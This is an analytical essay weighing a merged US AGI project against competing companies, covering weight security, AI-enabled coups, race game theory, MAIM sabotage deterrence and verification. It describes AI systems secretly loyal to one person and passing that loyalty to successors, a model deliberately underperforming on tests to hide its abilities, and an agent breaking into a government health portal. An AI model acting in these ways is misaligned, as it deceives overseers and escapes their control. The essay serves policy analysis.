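Forethought points out that faster development could reduce racing, because a country with a long lead has time to stop and run tests. Berg and Ho thought that pooling American chips would bring a very large training run forward by about a year. If the United States started six months ahead of China and gained that whole year, it would lead by 18 months and could spend a year on safety and still finish first. But if China also pooled its chips and gained a year, the lead would stay at six months, and everyone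 would have a year less to learn how to control AGI.

A merger might also slow America down. A large government project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas, and China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could count the bureaucracy as an advantage, but Aschenbrenner couldn't, because his plan needs a lead. Even a long lead might not allow much caution if the president had presented the merger to voters as a way to beat China, since any pause would look like giving up.

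Forethought guessed that a merger would make the race with China worse. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI's risks to national security, agreed that China would respond. Everyone they interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought that the project would use too much energy to be kept secret. They expected China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort, but they thought sabotage was just as likely if private companies got close to superintelligence on their own.

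They also argued that China was already racing, citing a Chinese plan from January 2025 to invest a trillion yuan in AI. They valued this at $275 billion, about twice the figure at market exchange rates, because a yuan buys more inside China. That adjustment makes sense for salaries and buildings but less sense for imported chips. The plan also shows only that China wanted a large AI industry, so a merger could still provoke China into starting an AGI programme.

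### Whether one site would be harder to rob

The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers, AI researchers and data-centre builders. They toured a $2 billion data centre with some of the soldiers, who found a way to disable it for about $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A cheap addition to the building could have blocked the simplest version of the attack.

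A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's security that together would have let someone copy the weights of its best model without being noticed. He said people had reported both flaws and the company had left them unfixed for months. Other researchers said that a single good idea could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

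The Harrises concluded from this that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government did. In that case, America had no real lead to protect until it fixed the developers' security.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and the published version has many redactions. The account of the data-centre attack is fairly convincing, since the people describing it had carried out similar operations and the site's security chief estimated the damage. The claim about every developer is weaker because it rests largely on the judgement of former officials, who know a lot about spies but also learned in their careers to assume the worst.

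The Harrises say a secure project would need a new data centre far from any city, because teams looking into upgrading an existing one had provisionally decided that they couldn't. Its parts would have to come from suppliers that China couldn't tamper with, although some parts had no suppliers outside China. Staff would have to disclose their past travel and their families' whereabouts, and hand over their phones for inspection. The government would also have to run operations against foreign spies and foreign AI projects from the first day.

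Vetting would be especially difficult. One senior researcher said that well over half of his company's researchers came from abroad, and Chinese intelligence can put pressure on people through relatives in China. The project would lose some of its best people if it excluded everyone with such ties, but it would keep much of the risk if it admitted them all.

A single project would have fewer security systems that can fail, and if the government ran it, it could use the best protection the state has. But Forethought expected it to attract earlier and more determined attacks. Some weaknesses also grow with size, since a bigger organization has more buildings to guard and more people whom attackers could bribe or threaten.

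Suppose three companies each have 200 researchers who know their company's best ideas. A spy at one company can steal only that company's ideas. If the companies merge into one project and everyone works together, a single spy can steal the ideas of all three. The project could prevent this by keeping its teams apart, but then it would lose much of the benefit of merging.

Forethought concluded that merging the companies' AI projects into one would make model weights harder to steal but would also make thieves try harder. It thought the merger would protect the weights better from weaker thieves than from China, which has very good spies and would have the strongest reason to use them. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his main worry about theft was China.

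Forethought saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though it said it was not an expert. The Harrises' list suggests one possible reason. If a single secure data centre would take years to build and need parts that only China makes, building four might be unrealistic. Overall, though, the Harrises' evidence is a strong argument for government help with security and a much weaker one for a merger. They wanted the government to help secure the existing companies whether or not the companies merged, and most of the energy and security specialists they consulted doubted that officials could run a frontier AI project from day to day.

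### How a few people could seize power with AI

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because rival companies check one another. They have the expertise to notice when a competitor is doing something dangerous and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their newest models quickly and cheaply, which gives everyone else some of the same abilities. A monopoly would have less reason to sell quickly or cheaply. A single project would also probably be closer to the White House, since a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

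The worst outcome would be a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse, and AI that could do all their jobs would remove that protection.

The simplest danger is that AI systems openly obey one person. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and a rushed programme might never settle what the robots should do when those orders break the law. Another danger is that AI systems are secretly loyal to someone. A company chief could tell obedient AI systems that do research to make the next generation of models loyal to him while appearing to serve customers. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those that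 control weapons.

A small group might also keep the best AI for itself. It could use millions of superhuman AI advisers to plan a campaign, hack military systems or design new weapons, while everyone else had much weaker tools. It might not need to overpower the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

All of this depends on AI far better than the systems of 2025. In 2025, hiding a loyalty in a well-known model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. The danger would grow as AI took over the work of building AI, because fewer people would be there to notice. It would exist even if AI stayed under human control, because a usurper needs a system that obeys perfectly.

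### A company chief and a president

Aschenbrenner thought that constitutional checks had worked against presidents, while nothing comparable restrained a chief executive. He is right about the comparison as things stand. A chief executive answers to a board, which may not know what is happening inside the computers. If AI had replaced most of the staff, the chief executive could insert secret loyalties into the company's models without asking anyone. To take over the country, he would still have to get those models into the armed forces or build his own weapons without the government noticing. Rival companies would make both harder, since they could examine his models and offer the Pentagon alternatives.

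A president starts much closer to power, because he already commands the army and appoints the people who run the agencies. He doesn't have an army that will obey any order, but automation could give him one. It could also weaken the courts. A ruling against a president works only if officials and soldiers treat it as binding. If AI did their jobs, the ruling would matter only if somebody had built the AI to obey courts. The constitution's long record comes from a government staffed by people, so it is weak evidence of how well the constitution would work in a government staffed by machines.

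Having AI systems put the law above any leader's orders could still help, but this is hard to specify. Forethought raises the case of a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what the law is. Someone would have to decide in advance whose interpretation the systems should follow, and a president would have every reason to want that to be his own.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued against relying on rival companies to check the state. He pointed out that the American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. That's a good reply to anyone who wants companies to deter the government by force. But nuclear weapons aren't much use for ruling a country, since they can't collect taxes, find dissidents or write propaganda. AI might do all of these,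 so a monopoly on it would give a president more power at home than a monopoly on nuclear weapons does.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows both kinds of check. The company refused to drop some of its limits on military use, and courts found that the Pentagon had punished it unlawfully. A merged project whose director the president could fire at will might never have refused. But Anthropic was able to keep refusing partly because courts backed it, and the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

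A merger could create a third potential dictator, the project's director. *AI-Enabled Coups* tells a story in which a government project called "Project Prometheus" centralizes frontier AI in 2030. Its appointed director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it build secret loyalties into everything the project makes. No outside organization is good enough at AI to find them. When the president threatens a foreign war, the director surrounds the White House with robots. The Harrises, who were far more favourable to a national project, had the same worry about an official appointed for four years.

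The coup report recommends avoiding a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. This seems reasonable to anyone who fears dictatorship most. But Forethought acknowledged that it put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others did. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a single authority that could stop the work.

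### Whether the companies would merge anyway

If a merger is inevitable, there is little point in debating its merits. Forethought considered three reasons to expect one and found none convincing.

One reason to expect a single project is that training runs may become so expensive that only one developer can afford them. But the number of companies a market can support also depends on revenue. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and customers will pay $300 billion for its services, three companies can split the revenue equally and each cover its training costs. Competition law also makes it hard for the last few rivals to merge.

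The first company to automate AI research might also pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought believed the government could prevent this, for example by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At Aschenbrenner's normal rate of progress, rivals would stay about a year behind. During an intelligence explosion at five orders of magnitude a year, they would be only about ten weeks behind, because the gap in compute stays the same while progress speeds up. The rule would also give spies more places to steal from.

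The last reason is that the government will want to be involved. Forethought agreed, but pointed out that this could happen through contracts and partnerships, without a merger. This casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's specific forecast that the leading developers will combine, but not on his broader forecast of state control.

AI could also be centralized without giving it to one government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects to company projects because they are insecure and lack legitimacy, and to a national project because somebody could use it to undermine democracy. It argues instead for a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. That would help only if the allies could say no in practice, which Britain's experience with the Quebec Agreement makes doubtful. Forethought also researched broader international projects, but by the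 time it published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it had no plans to continue most of that research.

### A warning before a training run

Aschenbrenner's example of a three-month delay shows the practical differences more clearly. Suppose a developer is about to start a major training run when its researchers notice an odd test result from the current model. The model may have deliberately done badly to hide what it can do, or the test may have been faulty. Three months would probably be enough to find out which.

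At a private company, the chief executive can order a delay the same day. But the researcher who noticed the problem normally has to persuade someone senior first, and many of the people the Harrises interviewed doubted that their bosses would act on signs of deception. They feared that a company under pressure would suppress the warning sign with a superficial fix and carry on.

Few outsiders would hear about a safety problem at a company. Researchers and officials told the Harrises that companies filtered what they told the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety results, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Outside evaluators working inside each company, as Amodei proposed in 2026, would make safety problems harder to hide. A company's directors could dismiss a chief executive who insisted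 on going ahead despite such a problem, but officials would probably need a new law to order a delay.

The delay would also apply to one company only. Suppose five companies face equally ambiguous evidence, that going ahead would in fact be disastrous, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This is a version of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. The 67 per cent figure is probably too high, because the companies' decisions wouldn't be fully independent. A single project as careful as the average company would have a 20 per cent chance of making the mistake, but it might be less careful if its leaders cared mainly about beating China.

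A government project's response to the same warning would depend on its rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed detailed rules without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Under these rules, any member of the technical staff could stop a run already under way by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the staff might have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors. Serious concerns would reach a board of technical experts and a senior official a few hours later.

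This is partly modeled on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. A spy could abuse such a power to halt work repeatedly, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require increasingly senior approval the longer a halt lasted.

In Aschenbrenner's case the training run hasn't started, so a different rule applies. Before it starts, the technical team would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If that meant two-thirds of a nine-member board, four doubtful members could block the run. Ambiguous evidence would therefore delay the run, whereas a company would go ahead unless somebody could justify a delay.

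| | Private companies, with no new law | One project under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the delay | The chief executive | The board, by withholding approval, or the president |
| Who would know | Some staff, perhaps the directors | Auditors, risk monitors, the board and a senior official |
| Who could overrule it | The directors, by replacing the chief executive | The president or Congress, by changing the board or its powers |
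| What other American developers do | Carry on | Nothing, since there are no others at the frontier |

In Aschenbrenner's version, intelligence reports of a Chinese theft arrive just as a company finds something wrong with its model. The company's chief might never hear of the reports, because they would be secret, and the intelligence agencies might not know about the problem with the model. A merged project would have the advantage of giving the same people both pieces of information. But those people would also feel the pressure to race more strongly than anyone else in the country.

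Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the president can stop a run alone, but the board has the final say on whether it resumes. A president who wanted to continue might dismiss members who had doubts. To keep the president from overriding the board, Congress would have to give it legal authority and probably protect its members from dismissal.

Some of these benefits don't require a merger. Forethought suggested that separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. That body could stop all five companies at once without its own AI. Aschenbrenner would say the body would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. But a board inside the Project would have to judge the same ambiguous evidence in the same three months. Its members would already know the people and the models, but it's otherwise unclear why the board would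 be much faster.

### Safeguards that suit either arrangement

Forethought believed the quality of either arrangement mattered more than the choice between them. Well-regulated companies would be better than an unaccountable monopoly, but a well-designed project would be better than companies under useless rules. Both good versions need a competent government, so a country that fails at one would probably fail at the other.

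Supporters and opponents of a merger both want better security immediately. Without settling who should own AGI, the government could warn companies about particular threats and help them test their defences, and companies could make the cheap repairs that the Harrises described.

They can also agree on searching models for secret loyalties. Forethought recommends examining the training data and code as well as the finished model, because a model with a secret loyalty may show no sign of it in tests. The search matters even more after a merger, since no rival would be left to find what the project's own auditors missed.

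Researchers need a safe way to report what they see. The Harrises wanted overseers to talk to researchers directly instead of relying on their managers, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let researchers complain anonymously through a representative. American law protects some contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but somebody with an ambiguous test result may be unable to prove one. Hastings-Woodhouse favoured a lower standard, requiring only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

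Nobody in this debate wants one person to control the most powerful systems. The Harrises proposed that leaders responsible for strategy, security and control should all have to approve dangerous training runs, and that nobody should use a highly persuasive model unsupervised. Forethought wanted the armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company couldn't gain control of them all. Buying from several suppliers would be difficult if the companies merged into one project, though the project could let independent companies adapt its models and sell their own versions.

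These measures can conflict. The fewer people who know a secret, the harder it is to steal, but the easier it is for those few to misuse it. Cleared auditors and members of Congress could monitor the work without making it public, though this would give spies a few more people to target. Forethought also wanted security that would stop a developer's own senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards. Aschenbrenner, who worried about a coup by a chief executive, would have reason to support that too, but the same protections would have to work against the officials who took the executive's place.

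## Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

An American project to build superintelligence first makes sense only if racing is a good idea, no matter who runs the project. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing isn't a good idea, even if China is a serious rival and superintelligence would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner says. Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, which wrote about soft nationalization, and Futerman is the critic who thought Aschenbrenner was helping to cause the race he predicted.

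Katzke and Futerman begin with two things a supporter of racing has to believe. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a nuclear power without suffering a nuclear attack in return. The second is that governments know this and will act to survive. There would be little reason to race unless the advantage were that large and rivals were pursuing it too. Katzke and Futerman assume both beliefs are true and ask what else would follow.

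### What the racers' own beliefs imply

A nuclear power feels fairly safe because it could hit back after an attack. If an American superintelligence could find China's submarines and shoot down its missiles, China would lose that protection once the system was ready. It would therefore have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories beforehand, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting. (Players in a game don't have to live with the results, so this is only weak evidence.)

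America has no lasting lead if Chinese spies can steal the model weights. But security good enough to stop them also takes away China's peaceful way of keeping up, which gives it more reason to use force.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over a building full of computers that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might alarm a rival just as much. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

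Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that if the racers' beliefs are right, it would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army. AI would also have to improve extremely fast for one country to get that far ahead before its rivals caught up or intervened, which would leave developers very little time to check whether the methods that controlled one model still worked on the next.

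Winning the race could also destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower China could probably use it to overrule Congress as well, and a project that worked quickly and in secret would give the public no chance to set limits on it. This gives voters a good reason to oppose the race, but it may have less effect on the people who decide whether to race, because a president who expects to hold that power himself may not see it as a drawback.

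Most of this argument doesn't apply if AI improves gradually, because a small lead wouldn't frighten anyone into a war. But a small lead would also be much less valuable.

### When holding back beats racing

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by building a weapon whatever the other does, so both build it even though both would be better off if neither did.

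The difference depends on how dangerous the race is, which is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that winning the race with superintelligence under control is worth 100 to a government. Keeping today's balance of power is worth 70, living under a rival's superintelligence is worth 20, and a catastrophe, either a nuclear war or loss of control, is worth 0. (All these values are invented.) A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. With no danger of catastrophe, the payoffs are as follows, with America's first in each pair:

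| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| America races | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

If China holds back, America gets 100 by racing and 70 by holding back. If China races, America gets 60 by racing and 20 by holding back. Racing is better for America either way, and China faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 60 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back.

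Now suppose that any race, with one runner or two, has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both countries. Every payoff falls by half except the one for mutual restraint:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| America races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

America would still rather race if China does, since 30 is better than 10. But if China holds back, America now gets 70 by holding back too and only 50 by racing. The game has become a trust dilemma. With these values, the change happens when the chance of catastrophe passes 30 per cent, because that is where racing alone stops being worth more than the status quo:

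100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70

America still has to decide whether to trust China. If *p* is the chance that China is holding back, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, then America should hold back when:

70*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 50%

The more dangerous the race, the less trust it takes:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Confidence America needs that China is holding back |
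|---|---|
| 30% or less | No amount makes holding back better |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% |

Katzke and Futerman use an example with payoffs much more favourable to holding back. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same method, a country would do better to hold back if it were more than about 11 per cent confident that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, so the numbers are not evidence that the real situation is one.

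How much danger a government would accept in a race depends heavily on what it hopes to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. Winning would add little to such a state's safety, so it might value today's balance of power at 95 out of 100 instead of 70, and it would prefer mutual restraint once the danger passed 5 per cent. A government that wanted Amodei's "eternal 1991" would gain more from winning, so it would accept more danger.

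The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the tables, a catastrophe is only slightly worse than defeat, which many people would find absurd. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, discussed the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If a catastrophe scores −300 and everything else stays as in the tables, the race becomes a trust dilemma at a 7.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 15 per cent, America would need to be about 53 per cent confident that China would hold back.

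The calculation so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if one country races and 30 per cent if both do, because competition makes them careless. If catastrophe still scores −300 and China races, America scores −28 by holding back and −48 by joining in. Both results are terrible, but America should hold back whatever China does, so it doesn't need to trust China. Supporters of racing usually assume that China racing alone is just as dangerous as both countries racing, and much of their argument depends on this assumption.

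*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, which also gives a racing country a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model produces the same kinds of situation and one more, in which the leading country pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. In this model, racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. A smaller prize for the winner, or doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, makes a pause easier to sustain.

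They concluded that there was little room for a pause, but that the room was growing as people took the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists and opinion polls, which reveal little about what Xi Jinping thinks. The work had not been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven authors belong to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

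The case for a trust dilemma is weakest when the two governments disagree about the danger. With the original values, an American government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would race even if it knew China was holding back. A Chinese government that put it at 50 per cent would like to hold back but would be right not to trust America. Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments are well informed, but well-informed governments may still disagree. Tegmark and Amodei both know a great deal about AI, and in 2024 they disagreed about the danger as much as these two imaginary governments did.

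### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first can expect an attack in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this with a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons, costs I to carry out, and brings damage D if it fails. It is worth trying only if the prize, V, is large enough:

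V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000 (both invented values), a strike with an even chance of working is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1,020. With a 1 per cent chance, the prize must be worth at least 100,000, which is more than almost any war aim is worth. A country racing to superintelligence faces no similar restraint. If it wins and keeps control of the superintelligence, the loser can't hit back, and if it loses control, both countries suffer, so the other gains nothing from having held back.

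In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country racing to build superintelligence could be attacked by a rival before it succeeded. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", rejected an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would depend on China doing nothing while America prepared to dominate it. They thought no great power would accept that, especially when the data centres would be enormous and easy to attack.

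*Superintelligence Strategy* expected rivals to sabotage one another's AI projects, and proposed turning this into a stable arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would spy on the others' projects. If it saw one making a bid for superintelligence, it might begin with covert interference to spoil a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centre if the work continued. This threat is meant to deter every country from making the attempt. The paper also recommended building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing in advance on which steps would follow which provocations.

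Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the main objections six months later. They stressed that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state attacks to stop its rival from succeeding, rather than to punish it for something it has already done. They compared it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while both America and China do.

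### Knowing when to attack

For MAIM to work, each country has to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because much of the progress came from better algorithms. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone, many with several sites.

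Arnold feared that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. He also feared that they might miss a new design and attack too late. Each government would know that the other might attack over a false alarm, which would give it a reason to strike first. Spying would add to the tension, because an agent who can check on a project can usually steal from it too.

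Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages governments to talk and be more open with each other. They are partly right, because poor information would frighten governments in any race, but it does more harm if they have already decided to attack when they see certain signs.

The most important sign to watch for in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only helps. But METR's investigators had Anthropic's cooperation in 2026 and could still give only a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign spy would have much more trouble telling when AI had gone from helping with research to doing it alone.

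David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different problem with this threshold. He thought a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months or years, and that countries could agree on earlier thresholds if they had better ways to check on each other. They also argued that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

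The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because vague thresholds work better for sudden events than for gradual ones. Everyone would notice a blackout across America, whereas AI is taking over research one task at a time. A government that did nothing when AI did half the research, and nothing when it did three-quarters, would struggle to explain why the next small step justified a war.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

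*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), questioned whether the threat would deter a determined country at all. China may as well try to build superintelligence, because if America wrecks the project, China will be without superintelligence, as it would be if it had given up, and will have lost little more than the money it spent.

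Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that some countries might try anyway, but thought MAIM would still help. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if its rivals threaten to attack only the most dangerous ones. If it still refuses to talk, others at least know what it intends. MAIM then slows a rival down rather than deterring it, and only for as long as the sabotage works.

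Sabotage may not work for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore don't want countries to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted America to protect its model weights from the best Chinese spies. The guards and sealed networks that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs, so America would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of war.

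Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised further doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, including that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja said this didn't matter, because a ruined training run stops a project whoever ruined it. But the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, for example, Washington might blame China.

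RAND researchers have suggested less confrontational approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint on both sides, mutual assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put resilience first, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They argue that an all-out race would seriously endanger American security if countries ran it expecting the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

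Resilience could help by making it less bad to come second. If living under a rival's superintelligence were worth 50 instead of 20 in the second payoff table, the confidence America needed in China's restraint would fall from 50 per cent to 38. Unlike sabotage, better protection for power grids and nuclear forces doesn't require knowing what a foreign laboratory is doing. But if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, no amount of protection will be enough.

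### Could anyone check that China had stopped?

The best answer from supporters of a race is that mutual restraint isn't achievable. If nobody can verify that China has stopped, they argue, America can't be confident enough to stop too, and would do better to build a lead and use some of it to work on safety. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a related point about a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute said a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it doesn't answer Katzke and Futerman, who want both countries to stop.

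They have a good reply to the idea of spending a lead on safety. An informed rival would tolerate an American project, they argue, only if it couldn't see how close the project was to success or if it thought it could still win. The project would be too big to hide. If China thinks it can still win, the race is close and America has no time to spare. A lead long enough for careful safety work is therefore also long enough to make China consider an attack. (China might still do nothing because it feared American retaliation more. In that case America could spend its lead in peace, but it would be relying on Chinese caution while claiming that China was too dangerous to trust.)

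On verification, Katzke and Futerman point out that the checks don't have to be perfect, because America needs enough confidence, not certainty. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Washington thinks there is an even chance that China is cheating. Inspections would catch 80 per cent of cheats and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that China is holding back rises to:

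0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

This is enough confidence if the chance of catastrophe is 40 or 50 per cent. If the inspections would catch only 30 per cent of cheats, a clean result raises confidence to just 59 per cent, which is enough if the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent but not if it is 40.

Arms control inspections are hard to arrange because they have to show enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that its enemies learn how to attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Later research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that inspections are easiest to arrange when a weapon looks different from civilian products and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it.

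AI in general fails both tests, since an army and an advertising agency can use the same model. Katzke and Futerman thought a project to build superintelligence would pass both. It would need exceptionally large data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet.

This was easier to believe in 2024. By 2026 there were many more huge data centres, and the companies that trained the best models also used their chips to serve millions of customers. Satellites can show a data centre's size and heat output, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or doing AI research. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that checking would get harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites or to train models with far fewer chips.

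Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and a way to check where chips are. A chip could, for example, answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Since nothing travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose chips smuggled to another continent, but it wouldn't show what they were computing. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls inside the chips could fill some gaps, and anyone cheating would have to get past all of them.

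In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described research on these methods as early but promising. The racers are probably right that nobody could have reliably checked a ban on superintelligence at the end of 2026, but they have less reason to think that nobody ever could. The main difficulty is time, because inspectors need years to develop and test their methods, and some forecasters expected AI to be better than the top human experts by the end of 2027. A race makes this worse by leaving governments less time to prepare. Katzke and Futerman, however, thought that a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle than technology.

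### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and China showed some signs of political will to cooperate on AI in 2026. Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that little further cooperation had followed. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start talks between their governments on AI. At the White House in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

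The American government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but didn't adopt it. The name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are, since they don't limit what either country can build or let anyone inspect it.

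Even the warning channel was mostly an outline. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an obvious reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. But each government would first need a system requiring its own AI companies to report such incidents.

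A working channel could still prevent a war. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If an American agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government, especially if the two countries had been threatening to sabotage each other's AI. A quick, believable explanation would then help a lot. Triolo thought the channel's survival depended on how well it protected sensitive information. The difficulty of protecting such information has also made arms treaties rare.

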